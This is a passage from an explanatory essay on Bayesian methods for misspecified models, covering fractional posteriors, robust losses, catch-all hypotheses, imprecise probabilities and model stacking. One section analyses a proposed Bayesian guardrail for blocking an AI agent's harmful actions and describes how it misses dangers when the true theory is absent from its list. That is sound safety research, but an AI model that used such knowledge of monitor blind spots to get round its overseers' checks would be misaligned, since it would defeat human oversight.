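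A regression with four coefficients was harder. The model assumed equal noise everywhere, but in the most severe version the noise had a standard deviation of 1 when the first predictor was in its top 5%, 0.01 when it was in its bottom 5%, and 0.1 otherwise. Here are the results over 1,000 simulated datasets, for regions meant to contain all four coefficients 95% of the time:

| Method | Average w, 100 observations | Coverage | Average w, 400 observations | Coverage |
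|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage matching | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Coverage matching's win is unsurprising, because Martin helped to invent it and the test measures exactly what it is designed to achieve. It is still the natural choice for someone who wants reliable intervals, and *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) notes that coverage matching targets calibration more directly than bootstrap matching does. But Wu and Martin say that nobody has proved that it always produces reliable intervals.

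The four methods gave such different answers because each rests on a different justification for w. Bayes' rule sets w, the weight of the data, to 1, and any other value needs a separate justification. An analyst who reports a fractional posterior should therefore say how they chose w and what they meant it to achieve.

### Why one number can't correct every parameter

Suppose a model estimates the average of some measurement at two hospitals, with the same number of observations from each. It assumes a standard deviation of 1 at both, but the truth is 2 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B. Hospital A needs w = ¼ and hospital B needs w = 4:

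| w | Coverage of the 95% interval, hospital A | Coverage, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 95% | Over 99.9%, with an interval four times too wide |
| 1 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.125 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

The third row uses the value of w from the bootstrap-matching formula. The formula averages the two ideal weights, so the hospital with little noise raises w above 1, which makes the other hospital's interval even worse. A similar effect may explain the method's poor results in the regression, where the noise also affects some coefficients more than others.

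Jewson describes two newer methods that reshape the log-likelihood instead of multiplying it by one number. With enough data, both give every parameter the sandwich variance. But they still only correct the width of the posterior, and a wider interval around the wrong value may not help.

### A regression that SafeBayes repairs

SafeBayes did poorly on coverage because it was designed for a different problem, in which the posterior favours the wrong models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives a regression example where this happens. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus noise. The analyst doesn't know how many predictors matter, so the prior covers 51 models, from one with no predictors to one with 50.

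In the control version, the noise has a variance of 1/40 everywhere, so the model is right. In the other version, each point has a 50% chance of being an ordinary one with a noise variance of 1/20. Otherwise, its predictors and outcome are all exactly zero. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the true regression line is still among the candidates. The model's only false assumption is that the noise variance is the same everywhere.

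Over 30 runs, ordinary Bayes favoured models with far too many predictors, predicted badly and was overconfident about its accuracy, even though the zeros lie exactly on the true line. It recovered only with much more data, and needed even more when there were 100 predictors to choose from. SafeBayes chose a smaller w and did well. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy, which is what a good method should need when half the points carry almost no information. In a similar experiment with polynomial curves and 100 points, it chose a w of about 0.4.

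The failure comes from averaging many overcomplicated curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average gives a narrow prediction at zero and a wide one everywhere else. This matches the data better than any single model can, because each model assumes the same noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayes therefore gets an excellent log score from a mixture of bad curves. After about 90 observations in one run, the mixture scored better than the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below 1 in 10 trillion if the model and prior were right. SafeBayes scores the curves one at a time, so averaging them does not improve its score. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing w do score the mixture, and they failed when Grünwald and van Ommen tried them.

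When the model was right, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in this experiment but better in another, where the analyst always used all 50 predictors. It did better there because the prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones. Computing time may be a bigger drawback. Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 values of w, which means computing 2,500 posteriors for 100 observations.

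They admit that the experiment was "evilly chosen", and the effect is weaker when the easy points scatter a little. But they cite a study that found the same pattern in real temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. An analyst who plotted the simulated data would notice the pile of zeros and could use a model that lets the noise vary. That fix is harder to find when there are dozens of predictors and the differences in noise are less obvious.

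### Fitting the combined prediction

Although a mixture that predicts better than any single model is a problem for someone who wants the right regression line, it can be an advantage for someone who only wants realistic ranges. The predictively oriented posterior, used earlier as a test for misspecification, has this advantage over a fractional posterior with a fixed w, which keeps narrowing as data accumulate even when no parameter value fits. For a straight line fitted to a sine curve, w = ¼ makes the band twice as wide, but the band still shrinks towards a wrong line.

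White and colleagues compared ordinary and prediction-oriented inference on models with the wrong form. They first fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from the curve 2xᵖ + 1, where a larger p means a stronger bend. As p rose, the ordinary posterior's ranges hardly widened, while the prediction-oriented ones widened enough to cover the data. Even when the curve bent only slightly, the prediction-oriented ranges were wider, so the method loses some precision when the model is nearly right.

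In the second test, White and colleagues simulated 64 measurements of the concentration of a pollutant carried by groundwater, including its dispersion by uneven ground. They then fitted a model that left out dispersion and had two unknowns, the water's speed and the diffusion rate. The ordinary posterior was concentrated on wrong values of both, and its predicted ranges did not cover the data. The prediction-oriented posterior gave ranges that covered the data and were still narrower than the prior's. Its parameter estimates were also closer to the truth, although the diffusion rate was still somewhat off.

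Adding a rough term for dispersion made the predictions more precise under both methods, but the ordinary posterior was still overconfident, and its estimate of the water's speed got worse. The best results came from both improving the model and changing the inference.

The main obstacle is computation, because the fitting procedure has to re-estimate the score of the mixture at every step. In the straight-line example, an estimate from 100 sampled parameter values could be wrong by about 600%, compared with at most 20% for the ordinary score. A reliable estimate took about 10,000 samples, which is too many for a slow simulator. For the pollutant, White and colleagues used a shortcut that treats each measurement separately. On the straight-line problem, this shortcut raised the combined variance of the two parameters from 0.44 to 1.96. White and colleagues also compared the ranges with the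 data used for fitting, so the study doesn't show how well the method forecasts new measurements.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

Suppose five hospitals report that 9%, 10%, 10%, 11% and 20% of their flu tests came back positive. A normal model with a standard deviation of one percentage point and a flat prior gives an estimated average of 12%, with a 95% interval from 11.1% to 12.9% that contains none of the five reported values.

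One remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution, which makes extreme values less surprising. Another is to replace the log-likelihood with a different loss. This gives a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × exp[−w × Σ loss(xᵢ, θ)]

With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, this is the fractional posterior again. The beta-divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, leads to a loss that limits the effect of outliers:

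loss(x, θ) = −(1/β) f(x; θ)^β + [1/(1 + β)] ∫ f(z; θ)^(1+β) dz

When β is close to zero, this behaves like the negative log-likelihood. In the flu example the integral is the same for every θ, so only the first term matters. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the reports, with weights proportional to

exp[−β(x − θ)² / 2]

With β = 0.5, a report one percentage point from the estimate has a weight of 0.78, and one that is two points away has a weight of 0.37. At ten points, the weight is about one hundred-billionth. Here is the best estimate when the fifth report changes:

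| Fifth report | Normal likelihood | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Beta-divergence, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Both remedies use a plausible report almost in full and largely ignore an implausible one. But the t-distribution's tails can be too light for this, as in a study of regressions, cited by Jewson, where it failed to ignore outliers. Total variation, which Jewson, Smith and Holmes preferred in their earlier paper, is another alternative to KL divergence, but it requires estimating the true distribution of the data, which is impractical with more than a few variables. The beta-divergence doesn't require that estimate.

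If the model is right, a robust loss wastes some information. With β = 0.5 and normal data, the variance of the estimate is 19% larger than necessary, so the analyst needs 19% more data for the same precision. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against typing errors. But if the fifth hospital really has an outbreak, the robust loss gives little weight to the most important number in the table. The analyst should therefore investigate every observation that gets a very low weight.

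The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves the best estimate unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower, so w again needs calibrating.

A loss can also target the quantity of interest directly. Wu and Martin simulated a study of how much a measurement such as blood pressure must improve before patients feel better. The usual method is to fit a logistic curve and read the threshold off it. When the curve had the wrong shape, 95% intervals from coverage matching contained the true threshold 74% of the time with 100 patients but only 24% with 400, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. SafeBayes intervals contained the true threshold 29% of the time with 400 patients.

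They then dropped the curve and used a loss of 1 for each patient the threshold misclassifies and 0 for everyone else. With coverage matching, the intervals for 400 patients were nearly three times as long and contained the true threshold 96% of the time.

### Treating the data as approximately right

Some errors, such as a slight bias in a coin-flipping machine or a laboratory test, affect the whole dataset. No observation stands out, and more data only makes the estimate of the bias more precise. For such cases, *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) suggests using a coarsened posterior, which assumes only that the model produced data close to those observed, whereas an ordinary posterior assumes that it produced exactly those data.

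They measure closeness by KL divergence and treat the size of the allowed gap as unknown, with an average of 1/α. The result is then approximately a fractional posterior with

w = α / (α + n)

However many observations there are, they never count for more than α.

Miller and Dunson's example compares the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it has some unknown bias, starting from equal probabilities. They allow for recording errors that shift the share of heads by about ε = 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1/(2ε²) = 1,250. If the coin is fair but errors raise the recorded share of heads to 51%, their formulas give:

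| Flips | w | Probability that the coin is fair, ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | Less than one in a million | 96% |

The coarsened posterior can still reject a fair coin. If the recorded share is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.4% with 100,000 flips.

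The same idea reduces the overconfidence in the paradox of the two wrong coin models. With 516 heads in 1,000 flips, ordinary Bayes gave odds of 430,000 to 1 for the 0.6 model over the 0.4 model. Both models are wrong by 0.1, so a suitable tolerance is ε = 0.1, which gives α = 50 and w = 0.048. The odds then fall to about 1.9 to 1.

Here w has a clear meaning because it follows from a stated tolerance. It also has to shrink as data accumulate, which suits a systematic error because such an error doesn't average out. In the interval example, the right value was ¼ at every sample size because the model misjudged random noise, which does average out.

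The tolerance is hard to choose because the data can't distinguish a biased coin from biased recording. Someone who knows how the data were collected has to set the tolerance, perhaps from an audit of past records. If the errors are smaller than expected, the posterior is wider than necessary, which Miller and Dunson call the method's main disadvantage.

### Models that exist only as simulators

Many models of epidemics and ecosystems are programs that can generate data but can't calculate a likelihood. The simplest way to fit one is approximate Bayesian computation. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, runs the program with each, and keeps those whose output is close to the real data on a few summary statistics. Problems arise when no parameter value can reproduce one of the observed statistics. Kelly and colleagues group the remedies into three kinds.

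The analyst can choose statistics that the simulator ought to reproduce. If an epidemic simulator doesn't model the weekend dip in reporting, weekly totals are better than daily counts. A median is safer than a mean when the data may contain outliers.

The analyst can also change the distance used to compare real and simulated data. One robust choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar points are across the two datasets with how similar they are within each. Kelly and colleagues cite a comparison on contaminated data in which it did better than KL divergence and another common distance.

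The remaining option is to add an unknown correction to each statistic, with a prior that keeps it near zero unless fitting the data requires a larger one. Kelly and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulator in which each value is a random shock plus θ times the previous shock. The simulator's output always has a variance of at least 1, but the observed series has a variance near zero and no correlation between neighbouring values. The sensible estimate is θ = 0, because the simulated values are then uncorrelated too.

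Approximate Bayesian computation estimated θ to be near zero. A popular alternative, which treats the statistics as normally distributed, favoured values away from zero because it measures each mismatch relative to how much the simulated statistic varies, and the statistics vary more when θ is far from zero. Adding corrections to the statistics brought the estimate back near zero. The correction for the variance also moved far from its prior, showing the modeller that the simulator was getting the variance wrong. With 100 observations, the simulated variance has to shift by about seven standard deviations to match the observed one. Ward and colleagues built a similar correction into their neural-network method, which also reports, for each statistic, the probability that the simulator can't match it.

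Kelly and colleagues report that lowering w in a fractional posterior was ineffective or even harmful when the likelihood was estimated from simulations, because it changes the width of the posterior but can't move its peaks.

### When to improve the model instead

Jewson accepts that a better model would remove many of these problems, but adds that the model should also be reasonably easy to interpret and compute, and that even very complex models can be wrong. Miller and Dunson say it is sensible to model the source of an error when that is easy to do. They also show how extra flexibility can mislead. They simulated data from two groups with lopsided distributions and fitted a model that assumed symmetrical ones. As the data grew, the ordinary posterior used more and more groups to fit the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. The extra groups would not harm a forecast,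 but they would lead a doctor looking for types of patient to find types that don't exist.

An analyst who knows what is wrong with the model should usually fix it. Changing the inference makes more sense when the checks show a misfit that nobody can explain, or when a decision has to be made before a better model is ready.

None of these methods can supply a missing variable. In the drug-testing problem, learning about the permitted medication reduced the probability of cheating from 96% to 49%. Setting w = ½ would reduce the 96% to 32% for every swimmer with two positive tests, whether or not they took the medication, and it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask the doctor.

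These methods also can't account for changes that occur after the data were collected. Coverage matching draws its imitation datasets from the old data, and the predictively oriented posterior widens only when the model fits the old data badly. If the hospital's 100 days of records include no wildfire smoke, every method in this section will produce a forecast that assumes no smoke.

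## Allowing for outcomes and errors the model leaves out

A hospital forecasting admissions can set aside some probability for smoke even if smoke never appears in its records, or for causes of admission that nobody there has thought of. Deciding how much is hard because people tend to set aside too little, and any formula for the right amount requires assumptions about what is missing.

### How people treat an incomplete list

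In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. After reading that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, the students divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

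| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | Not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Not shown |
| Ignition | 14% | Not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | Not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other" if nothing had been overlooked | 8% | 47% | 61% |

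On the first pruned tree, the share students gave to "all other" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by 6. Students gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall, so an incomplete list can make the total risk look smaller.

Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, assigned 22% to "all other" on the first pruned tree when they should have assigned 44%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other", while the students moved 16%. Experience may help somewhat, although only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one.

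Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes a fault tree doesn't list. People may not think of those causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones (credibility). Such trust is reasonable if a competent engineer drew the tree, but engineers leave things out too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. An analyst who treated the systems as independent would have multiplied five small probabilities and underestimated the chance of losing all five at once.

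### A probability for "something else"

Suppose a hospital sees a cluster of pneumonia patients. Its doctors assign a probability of 49.5% each to virus A and virus B, and the remaining 1% to a catch-all hypothesis that the cause is something else. The patients then turn out to have an odd combination of symptoms and test results.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of this evidence | Product | Posterior | Posterior without the catch-all |
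|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus A | 0.495 | 0.001 | 0.000495 | 47% | 91% |
| Virus B | 0.495 | 0.0001 | 0.0000495 | 5% | 9% |
| Something else | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 48% | – |

Without the catch-all, virus A gets 91% only because it fits less badly than virus B.

The weak point is the 0.05. Doctors can look up how often virus A produces these results, but "something else" could be a new virus or a chemical leak, so it doesn't give the evidence any definite probability. One rule is to spread the catch-all's probability evenly over the possible results. If the doctors distinguish 20 combinations of symptoms and tests, each gets 0.05. Grouping the combinations differently would change that figure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

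| Probability of the evidence under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% |
| 0.005 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 90% |

The doctors should choose this number before they see the results. Otherwise they could set it to 1, which would raise the catch-all's probability to 95%. To judge whether something is missing, they should ask whether some other explanation would make the evidence much more probable. Low probability under virus A isn't enough, since any exact sequence of ten coin flips has a probability of about 0.001 even when the coin is fair.

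### Adding a hypothesis later

The odds of virus A to virus B are 10 to 1 whatever number the doctors choose for the catch-all. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) proposes an "open-minded" Bayesianism that keeps such ratios. It requires a catch-all, but uses a set of probability assignments to describe the catch-all instead of a single one. If the catch-all could give the evidence any probability from 0 to 1, the posterior probability of virus A could be anywhere from 5% to 91%.

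When someone proposes a new hypothesis, a second updating rule splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. Suppose a doctor suspects a new virus, N, and assigns it a fifth of the catch-all's 1% prior. If the evidence has probability 0.2 under N and 0.0125 under the smaller catch-all, the weighted average is still 0.05, so viruses A and B keep their posteriors of 47% and 5%. N then has a posterior of 38%, and the smaller catch-all has 10%.

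But the doctor thought of N because of these patients, and people can always invent a hypothesis that fits what they have already seen. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the original proposal loses the standard Bayesian guarantee that forecasts eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. If the forecaster keeps adding false hypotheses tailored to past data, they might never settle on the true one.

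The paper offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. The forecaster assumes that a new hypothesis would have predicted the old evidence exactly as well as the forecaster did, so the hypothesis gets no credit for that evidence. Virus N would therefore start at its prior of 0.2% instead of 38%. To reach 50%, it would need new evidence about 500 times as probable under N as under the alternatives. This is a good defence against invented explanations, but it could cause delays during an outbreak. A hospital that suspects a new virus should test more patients immediately, since their results can count in full.

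### Estimating the unseen from a record

The catch-all's prior can sometimes come from data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is

P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a hospital has identified the microbe in 500 infections, and 12 microbes appear only once, the estimate is 12/500, or 2.4%.

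To see why this works, imagine setting aside each infection in turn and asking whether its microbe appears among the other 499. It doesn't for exactly 12 of them, so 2.4% of the infections would have been surprises. If n₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, the standard error is roughly

√[n₁(1 − n₁/N) + 2n₂] / N

With eight such microbes this is about one percentage point, so the 95% range is roughly 0.3% to 4.5%.

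The method assumes that the next infection comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Most of the 2.4% therefore belongs to uncommon microbes already known to medicine, and the figure is little help in estimating the probability of a virus that has just crossed from animals to people. If every microbe in the records appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, which is the error a catch-all should prevent. The method also doesn't predict what symptoms an unseen microbe would cause, so the doctors still have to guess how probable the evidence is under the catch-all.

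### Writing a new model for each question

Instead of reserving probability for missing variables, Wong and colleagues try to add the relevant ones as each question arrives. Their system answers questions about sports matches in these steps:

1. A language model translates the observations and questions into code, using names for variables that it will define later.
2. It writes eight descriptions of the relevant background, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It then scores them and keeps the best.
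3. It turns that description into a probabilistic program.
4. Standard software simulates the program many times and keeps the runs that agree with the observations. These runs give the probabilities.

In one story, a tug-of-war competitor named Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. The system added a variable for this injury, gave each athlete a 5% chance of it in each match, and cut an injured athlete's strength by 30%. Both numbers were guesses generated by the language model.

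The researchers compared the system with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and effort affect results. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with most of that explanation removed. In the third, 20 people wrote comments that would change their own predictions, and another 20 judged stories that included some of these comments.

In general, the system's answers matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half, both in the correlation between average answers and in the spread of answers. This is a loose standard, because people disagreed a lot. The system's advantage over language models answering directly was largest in the third experiment, and there was little or none on biathlon. Without a program, the language models often overreacted to a single surprising result, sometimes rating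 a usually strong athlete as weak after one loss.

The third experiment was only partly open-ended because the researchers chose nine of 81 comments, each about a single athlete, and left out general conditions such as rain. The system struggled to represent an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to code the order of events. The system used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model, and newer ones would probably write better programs.

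Answers that closely match people's can still be wrong. The athletes and matches were fictional, so there were no results to predict, and Wong and colleagues leave tests of accuracy to future work. A system that perfectly imitated the students in the fault-tree experiment would give "all other" 14% when it should give 47%. Programs written by language models can also run without errors but misrepresent the problem. Once written, the program is another fixed model and can't allow for anything the language model left out.

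### Forecasts without a list of answers

Forecasting questions usually offer a choice between yes and no, or among a few listed answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead ask questions such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. The forecaster gives one answer, with a probability q that it is right. The score, for which higher is better, is

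1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong

A 40% forecast therefore scores 0.64 if it is right and −0.16 if it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, a forecast of q has an expected score of 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p², so forecasters do best by naming the answer they think most likely and giving their honest probability for it.

The score ignores every other answer the forecaster considered. Suppose two forecasters both give candidate X 40%. One also gives candidate Y 35%, while the other has never thought of Y. If Y wins, both score −0.16. A Brier score over full lists of answers would penalize the second forecaster more. Ignoring the small probabilities they give to other candidates, the penalty would be 0.40² + 0.65² = 0.58 for the first and 0.40² + 1² = 1.16 for the second. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the problem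 and leave scoring several guesses to future work.

A grader also has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues use a language model for this. Two such models agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found them right at least 95% of the time.

The score also gives little reward for unlikely guesses. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.0025, compared with zero for not guessing. A language model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected score for the same guess to 0.0525, and the model still scores best by reporting q honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved. A buyer who wants a system to suggest unexpected possibilities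 should therefore ask how its developer rewarded guesses.

On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the resulting model scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about 15 times its size. But the researchers wrote the questions from news articles that contained the answers. A forecaster asked which company the US government will buy a stake in already knows to consider such a purchase.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

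An analysis can leave out its own errors as well as outcomes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Their test case is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The argument has four premises:

1. A calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound.
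2. The analysis may be unsound, because the theory is wrong, the model of the situation is wrong or someone made a mistake in the calculation.
3. If it is unsound, its figure gives no reassurance, and the risk could be much higher.
4. The overall risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

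Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the analysis has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and the risk is one in a thousand if it isn't. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated figure. A more precise calculation that reduced the calculated figure to one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. A second safety argument would help much more. If it also had a 99.9% chance of being sound, and its errors were independent of the first one's, both would fail only once in a million cases, and the total would be about one in 500 million. Two arguments that rely on the same physics would give less protection.

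The first premise is hard to dispute, and the fourth is a rule of probability. Good evidence also shows that people are too sure of their conclusions. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave odds of at least a million to one that they knew which of two causes of death was more common, they were right 90% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. But neither study measured how often a carefully reviewed calculation is unsound, so neither supports the specific figure of 0.1%.

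The obvious objection is that the last two numbers are guesses. Here is the total for other guesses, still with a calculated risk of one in a billion:

| Chance that the analysis is unsound | Risk if unsound: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a billion |
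| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 990 million | 1 in a billion |

The objection succeeds against any claim that the risk really is one in a million, but it doesn't justify the original figure of one in a billion. Anyone who relies on that figure is also guessing that the second term is negligible. If the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the second term is negligible only if the risk given an unsound analysis is well below one in a million. That is harder to defend for an experiment that nobody has tried than for ringing a doorbell, which people have done billions of times without disaster.

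Sometimes a track record can replace one of the guesses. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of one in a million for a new dam, and the calculation has a 1% chance of being unsound. Using 1 in 300 as the risk if the calculation is unsound gives a total risk of about 1 in 29,000. The 1% is still a guess, but the engineer could estimate it by checking how often similar calculations turned out to be wrong.

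### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't defend a single number can report a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Suppose the chance of an unsound analysis is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk in that case is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The overall risk is then between about one in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

A regulator that tolerates risks up to 1 in 10,000 can approve the project without settling the argument. One with a limit of 1 in 10 million can't, because the range includes values on both sides of that limit. Given only a single estimate of 1 in a million, it would have refused without seeing that the refusal depended on two guesses.

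The ends of a range are also guesses, and the regulator needs a rule for what to do when the limit falls inside the range. Always acting on the worst value guards against the project's risks but may ignore what would be lost by stopping it. The usual Brier and log scores are also computed from a single probability, so a forecaster who reports only ranges is hard to hold to account.

A very wide range may also never narrow. In the swimmers' drug test, a positive result multiplied the odds of cheating by 47.5. But someone whose prior range includes every probability between 0 and 1 still has that whole range after any number of tests. A range is therefore most useful when the analyst gives reasons for the values it excludes. The analyst should report it alongside a single best estimate, which others can score later.

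### A safety guarantee that needs the truth on the list

Missing hypotheses are also a problem for proposals to control AI systems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, and it is not known which is true. Averaging their predictions could hide a correct warning from a theory with low probability, so the proposal uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

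The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. Here is an example with α = 0.0004:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | Yes |
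| 2 | 9% | 5% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.99% | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.01% | 100% | No |

The average probability of harm is 2%, but the guardrail uses 60%. If its limit is 10%, it blocks an action that it would have allowed using the average.

The guarantee follows from Bayes' rule. If the true theory is on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that product, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, so the real risk is never higher than the figure the guardrail uses. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, the product is 0.0005. The table's α of 0.0004 is below this, so the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability. The guarantee applies even when conditions change over time, provided the true theory describes the changes.

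A true theory that isn't on the list has a prior of zero, so no positive α is small enough. If all four theories miss the same danger, the guardrail misses it too. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations from an unchanging source, the posterior would concentrate on the listed theories closest to the truth in KL divergence, as it does for other wrong models. Those theories could still be badly wrong about a rare harm that hardly affects the data.

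Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which an agent earns rewards but dies if a reward is too large. The test used 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally likely at the start, and always included the true one. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and the agent died often. It also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of killing the agent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories.

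A guarantee that holds with 95% probability in this game requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so safety and usefulness conflict even when the truth is on the list. The experiment didn't test cases where the truth is missing from the list.

Adding a catch-all doesn't solve the problem, because the guardrail needs a probability of harm for it. If that probability is 100%, the guardrail blocks every action for as long as it keeps the catch-all. If it is low, the catch-all gives no protection.

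Bengio and colleagues hope instead to derive bounds from partial explanations, much as a cautious person imagines ways an action could go wrong, but they list this as an open problem. The guardrail might then not need a single theory that correctly describes the whole world, although it could still miss a danger that none of the partial explanations includes.

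## Combining the system with other forecasts and human judgement

One model may leave out a danger that another includes or that a nurse has noticed. Combining sources can therefore correct omissions that no adjustment to a single model would fix. It can also make a good forecast worse if a weak source gets too much weight. Where past results exist, they should determine the weights. People who want to override the system should first have to say what information they have that the system lacks.

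### Weighting several models

A user with several models could weight each one by its posterior probability, which is called Bayesian model averaging. This can work well if one of the models is true, but if all of them are wrong, nearly all the weight eventually goes to just one of them.

Stacking instead chooses the weights by how well the combined forecast predicts data that the models haven't seen. Yao and colleagues do it in three steps:

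1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and note the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that maximise

Σ log [w₁ p₁(yᵢ | other data) + w₂ p₂(yᵢ | other data) + …]

In the fair-coin example from Yang and Zhu, with models of 0.4 and 0.6, equal weights correctly give heads a probability of 50%. With 516 heads in 1,000 flips, the best-scoring mixture gives heads a probability of 51.6%, so stacking puts 58% of the weight on the 0.6 model:

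| Method | Weight on the 0.6 model | Forecast of heads | Average log score lost per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Stacking | 58% | 51.6% | 0.0005 |
| Bayesian model averaging | Over 99.999% | 60% | 0.0204 |

Yao and colleagues give a similar example in which the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4. The eight candidate models have the right standard deviation, 1, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, model averaging puts nearly all its weight on the model with mean 3, which loses 0.08 in average log score. A mixture of 60% of that model and 40% of the one with mean 4 has the right mean and is only slightly too wide, so it loses about 0.01. With enough data, stacking finds a mixture at least as good.

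Duplicates also distort model averaging. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the model with mean 4, the copies took more of the weight and model averaging's forecasts got worse, while stacking's hardly changed. Stacking's stability is useful when a language model writes the candidates, because many of its programs may be nearly identical.

In another simulation, 15 predictors affected the outcome, but each of the 15 models used only one. Stacking seemed to predict better than the six alternatives, even with little data. When Yao and colleagues included the true model among the candidates, stacking found it in large samples. Model averaging did not, because it was sensitive to the priors on the models' parameters.

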